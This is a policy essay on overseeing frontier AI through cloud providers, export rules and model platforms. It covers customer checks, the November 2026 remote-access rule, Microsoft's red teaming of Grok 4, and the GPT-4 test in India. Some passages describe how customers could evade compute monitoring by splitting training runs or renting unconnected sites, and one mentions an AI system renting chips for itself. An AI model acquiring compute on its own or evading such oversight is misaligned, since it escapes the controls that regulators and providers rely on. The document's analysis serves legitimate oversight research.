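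Governments can control rented chips more finely than sold ones. Once a chip has been sold abroad, the seller cannot take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access at any time and limit how much computing power each customer gets.

Egan and Heim's proposal covered only the development of models, though they thought that overseeing the compute used for deployment might become useful later.

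### Four roles for a compute provider

A year later, Heim and colleagues extended the idea to deployment and described four roles a cloud provider could take on: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. A developer that rents a large cluster to train a frontier model would encounter its provider in all four roles.

As a securer, the provider guards the building, keeps the hardware's built-in software up to date, runs firewalls and separates one customer's work from another's. The developer remains responsible for its own staff, passwords and code. Heim and colleagues think good practice on both sides stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. They suggest the law could set higher security standards for providers that host frontier models. Security matters for any deployment gate because a thief who has copied the weights no longer needs permission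 from the developer or a regulator to run the model.

As a record keeper, a cloud company stores information about its customers and their chip use without analysing it. If a model later causes harm, investigators can use the records to find the company that trained or ran it. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get high-level usage data on request, while the details of a customer's use would stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them.

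A verifier compares the records with what the customer declared. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A customer says it is training several small models, but its chips work together as one cluster for three months. The provider would ask for an explanation, as a bank would about a strange transfer, and refer the case to the regulator if the answer was poor. Egan and Heim add that identity checks could catch an AI system trying to rent chips for itself, since it would not be a legitimate legal entity.

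A cloud provider acting as an enforcer responds to violations. It could withhold chips until the developer showed that it had notified the government or obtained an approval. It could also slow a job down, pause it or close the account. The grounds for acting might come from the provider's own checks or from a law enforcement agency. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer loses access to compute, official channels between providers and regulators, and a way to appeal. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June 2026.

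In this design, the regulator makes the important decisions and the provider carries them out. A provider could also write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them itself, but it would then be using its own judgement about a customer it has a financial reason to keep.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues used privacy policies, published data and six interviews with large and small compute providers to describe what a provider can see.

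| Information | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Which machines work together, and on what type of job | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of chips and memory within a server | A closer estimate of the type and size of the job | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
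| Code, data and settings | Which model is running and what went into it | The provider normally cannot look |

A cloud provider can use billing records to make a first estimate of how much computing a customer has done. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in use and an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice). It can refine the estimate with counters inside the chips that record the number of instructions executed. The total is an upper limit on the size of any single job, because the customer may have split the time between several jobs.

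A customer's total computing use is not enough to distinguish training from serving (running a finished model for its users). According to Heim and colleagues, a frontier training run in 2024 would probably have kept tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, exchanging data with each other in regular patterns and communicating little with the internet. When a model is being served, requests come from outside, the load tends to rise and fall with demand, and small groups of chips can each run a copy of the model without communicating with the rest.

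Researchers have had some success in classifying jobs from such signals. Heim and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which classifiers trained on records of AI jobs from an MIT computing cluster distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Other groups classified different kinds of scientific computing about as accurately, in some cases using only power consumption. But separating training from serving is a different task from sorting model designs, and the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware and with fairly standard software. Even 95% accuracy may be too low in practice. A provider that classified 1,000 jobs at that rate would get about 50 wrong, and some of those mistakes could lead it to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

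The difference between the two patterns also changes with the technology. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores it receives. Much of the computing goes into generating those attempts, which is the same work a model does for its users. A classifier built around the training runs of 2024 would probably recognise such runs less reliably.

Heim and colleagues would therefore combine automatic classification with questions to the customer. The provider first lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model, and collects examples of how different jobs behave on it. It then verifies the identity of each customer who uses that hardware, asks what they intend to run, and compares the answer with the measurements. If the classifier is unsure, a person follows up, so an error would usually lead to a conversation with the customer instead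 of an accusation.

A customer could still try to avoid detection. Just as money launderers break a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit, a developer could train part of a model with one provider and the next part with another, so that no single provider's total passed the threshold. To catch this, providers would need to share information and look at how fast a customer was using compute as well as how much it had used.

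A provider cannot learn from any of these checks which model a customer is running, or whether the model passed a safety test. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible", since providers already do it, but they judge that a provider cannot at present cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a regulator refused to approve a model, the provider could close the developer's whole account, which would also shut down the developer's approved models and research, or it could ask the developer to withdraw the model and trust that it had done so. A cloud company does know which models it sells through its own model platform, and attestation might one day let customers prove what they are running, but an ordinary rental contract gives the provider neither that knowledge nor that proof.

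### Training and serving in numbers

The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A training run at the threshold then takes 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 96 days on a cluster of 30,000 chips. Heim and colleagues estimate more, about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, partly because they assume 34% utilisation. On either estimate the developer needs tens of thousands of chips for about three months, and no provider could overlook a customer of that size.

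Serving a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1 terabyte of memory. A server with eight chips of 80 gigabytes each has 640 gigabytes, so two servers can hold the model with some memory left for users' conversations. They contain 16 chips, compared with the 30,000 needed for the training run. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, those 16 chips would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a five-hundredth of the training threshold.

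A check designed to catch frontier training would therefore miss a customer running a frontier model for a few dozen people. The government could lower the threshold to 16 chips, but providers would then have to investigate many start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses. The proposal would lose its main attraction, that it affects only a handful of very large customers.

Mass deployment is easier to detect. If one copy of the model ran on 16 chips and could handle 200 conversations at once, a million simultaneous users would need 5,000 copies, or 80,000 chips. A cloud provider could therefore notice a developer serving a popular product about as easily as it could notice the developer training a model, and could refuse to host the product. But some of the most feared misuse needs far fewer chips. A criminal group that wanted a model to search for software flaws might need only one or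 two copies.

Compute providers are thus much better placed to control frontier training than deployment in general. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a provider or regulator would have to decide whether to allow a training run based on its size and the developer's plans. Size is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute.

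### Attempts to write customer checks into American law

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) explains that the proposal carried out two executive orders, President Trump's January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify the beneficial owners of their accounts. Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024) defines a beneficial owner as someone who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer whose computing job could train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

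The proposal applied to shared servers. It also applied to data centres where a provider runs machines for a single client, according to DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). Commerce could have banned or restricted accounts if it had reasonable grounds to think a foreign person was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. But Heim and colleagues point out that the proposal gave the government no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused. It also would not have required reports on American developers' training runs.

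The public comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require training reports. The identity checks come from Trump's 2021 order, so Commerce could still return to them.

In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled the export of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls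 In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this also removed the control on model weights.

The Remote Access Security Act would address the same gap by giving BIS power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists two Republicans and two Democrats behind the Senate version. The Senate had still not passed the bill by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

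### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate to act. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is the closest thing the United States now has to a customer check on rented compute. Its stated aim, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to stop companies based in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centres.

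Under the rule, anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies from the restricted countries. The exporter is therefore expected to ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. According to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), if the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, the exporter is presumed to have known of the forbidden use. The exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping.

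The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting that much compute to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days of the rule's start, by 17 February 2027. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also needed when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the compute to train or supply models for a restricted company. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

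BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low, since the diffusion rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order.

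The 750-chip limit is low for training, because at 40% utilisation 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. It is fairly generous for serving, because 750 chips can hold 46 copies of the trillion-parameter model. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by dividing a training run between sites. Separate copies of a finished model don't need linked sites, so a company could apparently stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected places.

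The legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that online services, including rented computing capacity, are not exports. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the new power. BIS nevertheless claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the claim to an October 2023 rule, which barred exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention rented compute. A data centre that challenged BIS in court could cite the agency's earlier advice. The administration was also divided. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

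Some of the checking has moved to the chip maker. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia cannot monitor the chips after delivery, but it can refuse later orders, which gives it leverage over data centres that want to expand.

The rule does little to stop the deployment of unsafe models, because it applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, regardless of whether a model has passed a test. It covers hardware abroad, so it doesn't make an American cloud company check who rents its chips in Virginia or Texas. An American developer with a badly protected model could keep renting compute at home.

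### Privacy, trade secrets and market power

Civil liberties groups objected to the 2024 proposal. In *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology said that providers would have to demand documents from their American users to establish that they were not foreign. Providers would also have to keep foreign users' names, card numbers and internet addresses for long periods, which might breach European data protection law. The Center's most serious objection was that the proposal would have compelled providers to give the government subscriber details, which the Stored Communications Act prohibits without a subpoena or similar legal process.

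Heim and colleagues answer that a scheme limited to frontier AI would affect a small number of companies and few private individuals, and European law protects individuals much more strictly than companies. Providers could also keep most of the information to themselves and contact the government only when they suspected a violation. This addresses most of the worry about ordinary users, but the Stored Communications Act is still a problem because a company can be a subscriber too. Congress might have to amend the law before providers could report without a subpoena.

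Developers worry that detailed usage data could show a rival how large their next model is and roughly when it will be ready. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and also rent chips to other developers. They already have the billing records, so the additional risk comes from closer measurement and from sharing data with governments or other providers. Heim and colleagues recommend clear contractual limits on how providers collect and use the data. They concede that even measurements taken without opening a customer's files could expose something about the contents.

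Foreign customers may worry more about the US government than about a rival developer. In 2022 it used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. A foreign company that expects similar treatment has a reason to rent chips from a provider outside the US. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a foreign customer to the customer's own government, if that government is a US ally and agrees to share some of the information.

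Any compliance regime favours companies that can afford the staff to handle it. Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to providers able to host frontier workloads, and those providers are already large. Their small number also makes the scheme easier to run, since a regulator would deal with far fewer companies than a banking supervisor does.

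But a concentrated market also means providers have often invested in the developers they would check. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the two have close financial ties. They propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and, if necessary, limits on such partnerships. Amazon reported the flaw in Fable 5 despite its stake in Anthropic, but it had no duty to do so.

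### Developers that own their data centres

Developers such as Google and Meta supply much of their own compute, so no outside cloud company can check how they use it or cut it off. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep the same records on their internal use that a cloud company would keep on its customers. Those records would help a regulator, but they would not create an independent gate.

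The government could at least find out where the large clusters are. Biden's 2023 order required owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is 100,000 chips. A cluster of 30,000 could therefore have completed the training run described above without being reported. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold was too high to capture every cluster able to train a frontier model. They favour adding a register of chip sales and occasional inspections. If an inspection found a violation, there would still be no provider to cut off the developer's access to chips. The government would have to order the developer to stop, as it did with Anthropic, or prevent it from buying more chips.

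### Foreign clouds

Strict rules in one country can send customers to another, as has already happened with export controls. As the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes the November rule as a response to this practice.

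Heim and colleagues propose a club of countries that would reserve access to the most advanced chips for members with adequate customer checks. The model is again finance, where access to American banks depends on following international standards against money laundering. The United States and its allies have the leverage to do this because they control production of the most advanced chips. The November rule uses some of that leverage. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur, for example, now has to answer questions about its tenants if it wants American hardware.

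That leverage would weaken if other countries produced competitive chips, and American chip makers would lose sales in the meantime. Some governments may also welcome business that others turn away, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. A club could probably still make it hard to train a frontier model in secret, because few places have 30,000 suitable chips. It would have much less effect on serving a model, because a small foreign provider could do that with two spare servers.

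### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it without the developer, on chips rented from any provider or on two servers of their own, so closing the developer's account does not stop them. To stop them, providers would have to recognise the model among thousands of customers' jobs without looking at the code, which Heim and colleagues say they cannot do. Even if they could, they could not stop a user with private hardware.

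Customer checks would still help in some cases. If someone used a rented server to attack a hospital, the provider could close the account once it learned of the attack, and its records might help the police find the person responsible, but these measures limit harm only after it has begun. To prevent the release of a dangerous open-weight model, a provider would have to act while the developer was still training it and needed a large cluster. If the developer were in China, the provider could do this only if the developer rented from a data centre covered by the November rule. An American provider could not stop a developer from training a model on its own cluster inside China.

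The usual reply is that open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, so the most dangerous abilities remain behind a gate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months. If that estimate holds, a regulator that kept a closed model off the market because of its abilities would have about four months before anyone with 16 chips could run something similar. Defenders could use that time to fix the software flaws the model could find. After that, the gate would mainly restrict the customers of the developer that had complied.

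## How cloud companies decide which models to sell

A cloud company can remove a single model from its own model platform without closing the developer's whole account. It can therefore block a model more precisely through the platform than through a rental contract, but only for sales made on that platform.

### From the developer to the customer

Microsoft sells a selection of models on its Foundry platform under the label "Direct from Azure". It hosts and manages these models itself, and customers buy them through Azure under a single licence with one bill. Microsoft says in *grok-4.3*, its catalogue entry for a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, that it picks these models for "market-differentiated capabilities". It considers models for their commercial appeal, and safety testing then influences how it sells them.

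Microsoft can refuse or restrict a model at several points. It can decline to make a deal with the developer. If it makes one, it tests the model and can postpone or cancel the launch. Before moving the model to general availability, it can limit it to a private preview for a few customers or label it a preview, as it does with Grok 4.3. After launch, it can add conditions, remove the model from the catalogue or cut off a customer who breaks its rules. Amazon and Google have the same basic choices, since each runs its own catalogue and customer accounts.

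Microsoft's usage rules bind its customers but don't set a safety standard for models. Its Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct, as summarised in a statement about its work for the Israeli government (Microsoft, 2025), require human oversight and access controls, and forbid customers to use its cloud or AI services to harm people or organisations. These terms give Microsoft grounds to cut off a customer who breaks them. The entries for xAI's models describe how the models did in Microsoft's tests but give no pass mark, so a developer can't tell how badly a model would have to do before Microsoft refused to sell it.

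### Filters and refusals

Customers who use Grok 4.3 on Azure must run Azure AI Content Safety, a filter that checks messages for harmful material. They must also use a system safety message, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's request.

Some evidence suggests that such instructions help. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt included a refusal policy, because the model reasoned through the policy before answering. Adding a warning about jailbreaks greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded. But a business that builds its own product on a model normally writes the system prompt itself, and if it leaves the policy out, its users get a less protected model than the one xAI tested.

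Filters act on individual messages, while a refusal to sell keeps the whole model off the platform. This difference matters most for harms that nobody has built a filter for. Microsoft warns that Grok 4.3 may produce harms that Content Safety doesn't cover, and that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks". It tells customers to run their own evaluations before putting the model into a product.

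Filters disrupt legitimate users less than withdrawing a model does. A bank that uses Grok to summarise contracts is unaffected when a filter blocks a request for violent material, but it would have to rebuild its product if Microsoft withdrew the model. A cloud company will therefore usually try a filter first. The model stays in use, though, so preventing harm depends on the filter catching harmful material.

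### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board for deciding when a model was ready. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. Microsoft said in 2023 that the review came before a model's first release or its use in later products. By then, the companies had used it for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

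Two journalistic investigations found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without this board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the more recent one, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Microsoft ran the test in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, on people who did not know they were using GPT-4, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the other, from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Both investigations drew on insiders, possibly including some of the same people.

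In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Madhyamam reports that the company later confirmed it had used GPT-4 in India.

Microsoft had at least one public warning about its chatbot before it launched the new Bing chatbot in February 2023. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, posted replies from a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney on the company's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to those that alarmed journalists after the launch. It is unclear whether GPT-4 wrote the replies Gupta posted. In Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with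 Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, a Microsoft spokesperson says that the company had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. According to a New Yorker account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took a board member aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. According to Hagey's book, Altman also told them the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

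In India, Microsoft tested OpenAI's model in a search engine against OpenAI's advice. The usual worry is the reverse, that a developer will rush a model out and a cautious partner will have to restrain it. Once OpenAI had given Microsoft a working model, the safety board's decisions took effect only if both companies chose to follow them. No outsider could enforce those decisions or was likely to find out when one of the companies ignored them. The people in the test could have switched to another search engine, but nobody had told them about the experiment, so they had no reason to.

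### Grok 4 on Azure

Microsoft was quick to sell xAI's earlier models. It offered Grok 3 as a free two-week preview from 19 May 2025, in time for its annual developer conference (*Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*, 2025). The Verge reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed for this launch, according to Çıtak's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Earlier that year he had also hurried the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 onto Azure.

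Microsoft took longer with Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, days after its Grok chatbot had posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on Musk's social network, X. A week after the release, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had published no system card, the safety report that developers normally issue with a new model. Microsoft therefore had little safety information from xAI, and spent July red teaming the model, or attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. One source told The Verge that some of the early results were "very ugly". In August, Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a limited number of customers instead of a full launch.

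That quotation comes from a single unnamed person, and Microsoft declined to comment on the record. But the company's published findings are consistent with it. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), a catalogue entry last updated that September, says the company's evaluations found the model "less aligned" than others Microsoft had tested and sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

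Microsoft sold Grok 4 anyway. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says that Microsoft and xAI had worked on the model's safety for a month and that the content filter was on by default. It also warns that Grok 4 "is not a deploy and forget model". The tests thus delayed the general launch by about two months and led Microsoft to add a filter and a warning. Meanwhile, anyone could get the model directly from xAI, which had offered it since July.

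Microsoft reached similar conclusions about later versions. Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* describes the model as "less safe" than the others in the direct range, with significantly higher jailbreak success rates, yet lists it as generally available. Microsoft has tightened its conditions slightly, from telling Grok 4 customers that they "should" use the content filter and a system safety message to requiring both for the newer models.

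There is a reasonable case for selling a weak model on these terms. A business that wants Grok can buy it from xAI, and if it buys through Azure it at least gets Microsoft's filter and a frank assessment of the model. Few sellers publish such unflattering test results about their own products. However, the warning reaches only the customer, and anyone the customer harms with the model will probably never have read it. Microsoft is also willing to sell a model that it considers less safe than the rest of its range, so its minimum standard must be lower still, and it hasn't said what that minimum is.

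### The Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off services to a customer. The case shows how a cloud company finds out about misuse and how fast it can respond, although Microsoft did not withdraw a model.

Employees and members of the public had complained for months about reports that the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI in the Gaza war. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and an outside firm had helped with the fact-finding. Microsoft also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

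On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reports that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

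Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the company had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company needs such information to bill its customers, so Microsoft presumably had much of it in May, when it found nothing wrong. It lacked a specific allegation to check the data against until The Guardian raised what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations".

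Fifty days passed between the article and Microsoft's decision. According to Guardian reporting in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the Israeli military's Unit 8200 appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment. If the sources are right, the unit kept its data and had a replacement supplier in mind before Microsoft finished investigating.

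A customer who used a model for something dangerous could probably move in the same way. It might even be easier, because the customer would have no enormous archive to transfer and would only have to connect its software to another seller of the same model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026, six months after Microsoft restricted a military customer, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in an attempt to punish the company for restricting the military's use of its models. Such a label normally suggests that a supplier's products are insecure or that a hostile state might tamper with them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Pentagon instead objected because Anthropic would not lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons.

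President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth both gave the government six months to stop using Anthropic's tools. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", but two lawsuits were still open in early May, and the two sides were still in court in June.

The cloud companies sell computing to the US military and also sell Anthropic's models. If the Pentagon could make them choose between the two, it could push a developer off the main platforms without proving that any of its models was unsafe. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all still selling Anthropic's models in June, three months after the designation. Anthropic faced losing its government business, but it kept its largest routes to private customers.

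The episode shows a risk in having governments work through cloud companies. An official who can quietly press a platform to drop a dangerous model can also press it to drop a developer whose safeguards are inconvenient. The two cases might look the same to outsiders, since in both a model disappears from the catalogue and the government cites national security. Published safety criteria and a right of appeal would make them easier to tell apart, because the platform would have to name the test the model had failed. Anthropic's refusal to help with autonomous weapons would then be hard to present as a safety failure.

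### Investors, landlords and competitors

Amazon has several interests in the models it sells. The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards* describes it as a developer of its own models, a leading supplier of infrastructure to AI companies, and the owner of the Bedrock marketplace, where customers can buy its competitors' models. If Amazon took an Anthropic model off Bedrock, it would lose sales and might reduce the value of its investment in Anthropic. It might also rent out fewer chips, because a model with fewer users needs fewer of them.

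A platform earns more when its customers use a model more. When Microsoft announced Grok 4 on Azure, it charged $5.50 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $27.50 per million tokens the model produced. A business that sent a billion tokens and got 200 million back would have paid $11,000. Microsoft bills customers for the Grok models it hosts (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft Adds Musk's Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI's Disapproval*) and presumably keeps part of the money, so each month of delay cost it some income.

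Investment can also bring formal power over a developer. In the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, discovered that the company's deal with Microsoft gave Microsoft the right to block any merger. A cloud company could in principle negotiate a similar veto over unsafe releases. But the merger clause protected Microsoft's commercial position, and an investor has much less reason to seek a veto that would mainly delay its own returns.

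A cloud company that builds its own models, or has backed one developer, could also gain by treating a rival's model harshly. Microsoft is OpenAI's longstanding partner, and its most critical published findings concern xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors. There is no evidence that the partnership influenced the tests, and Grok's public record gave Microsoft plenty of reason for concern. Microsoft also publishes benchmark scores that outsiders can check alongside its findings. A developer that suspected unfair treatment would have less evidence to examine if Microsoft rejected its model in private.

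The usual argument is that liability and reputation make cloud companies careful. They sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which may take all their computing business elsewhere after a scandal, and a single model brings in little by comparison. A business that buys a model from Microsoft under Microsoft's licence will complain to Microsoft first when something goes wrong, and may sue it. A written finding that the model was less safe than others it sold would make it hard for the company to claim it didn't know. But the finding also helps the company's defence, because it shows that customers were warned and told to do their own tests.

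Reputation probably did affect the Grok 4 launch. Çıtak reports that the pro-Hitler posts caused considerable concern inside Microsoft while it was preparing to sell the model. Public criticism and employee complaints also came before both of Microsoft's reviews of the Israeli contracts. But concern for reputation works best against harms that people can see and trace to the company. The harms that Microsoft names in its Grok entries, such as hateful, sexual and violent content, are easy to see and trace because any user can post a screenshot. If a criminal used a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, investigators might never learn which model it was, let alone which platform had sold it. Reputation also matters less if every platform sells the same model, because none of them stands out for selling it.

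An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters in September 2026 that developers should release models when they are "ready and safe to use", after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had earlier called on the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also backed a more measured pace, and their companies had agreed to work together on safety. Amazon did not call for a slowdown or say whether it would take similar steps.

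Almost any developer could agree with that statement. It leaves open who decides that a model is ready, and Amazon did not promise to keep models off Bedrock until they met a stated test. That promise would have constrained Amazon, because it would eventually have had to apply the test to Anthropic's models and its own.

### When one platform refuses

xAI could do without Microsoft in the summer of 2025 because it sold Grok 4 itself. The private preview kept it from the bulk of Azure's business customers, who find it convenient to buy a model through an account they already have. Some large companies also take months to approve a new supplier, so a missing catalogue entry can cost a developer real revenue. That may be enough to persuade a developer to fix a problem, particularly a small one with no sales force. It doesn't stop a determined user, who needs only an account with the developer.

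A cloud company's refusal to sell a model limits deployment even less when the model is open-weight, like DeepSeek R1. If Microsoft had declined to offer R1, its customers could still have run the model on rented Azure servers, without Microsoft's filter.

A cloud company that also rents chips to the developer could end that rental too, and the developer might then be unable to serve even its direct customers. But this would probably break a contract worth billions of dollars, and no cloud company is likely to do it because of its own safety tests.

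If the three large platforms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, refused a model together, they would have more effect than one acting alone. The developer would lose most of the business market it reaches through the cloud, though it could still sell directly. But the platforms compete with the developers whose models they would exclude, and an agreement to boycott a developer could expose them to a competition lawsuit. A law requiring platforms to refuse models that fail a public test would remove most of that legal risk. It would also keep the first company to refuse from losing customers to the other two.

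## Tests before release by United States agencies

If cloud platforms had to refuse models that failed a public test, someone would have to run the test. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI already tests frontier models before release, but only when the developer agrees, and it has no power to stop a launch. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second process, led by national security agencies, which is also formally voluntary.

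### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". As Tom's Hardware notes, the work changed little. CAISI still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It now has a third name, because Trump ordered officials in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes much the same role under the new name.

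No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or replace its head without Congress. By May 2026 some lawmakers had drafted bills to change this, but none had passed. That spring Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic equity to become CAISI's director. Officials reportedly pushed him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House was worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Chris Fall replaced him.

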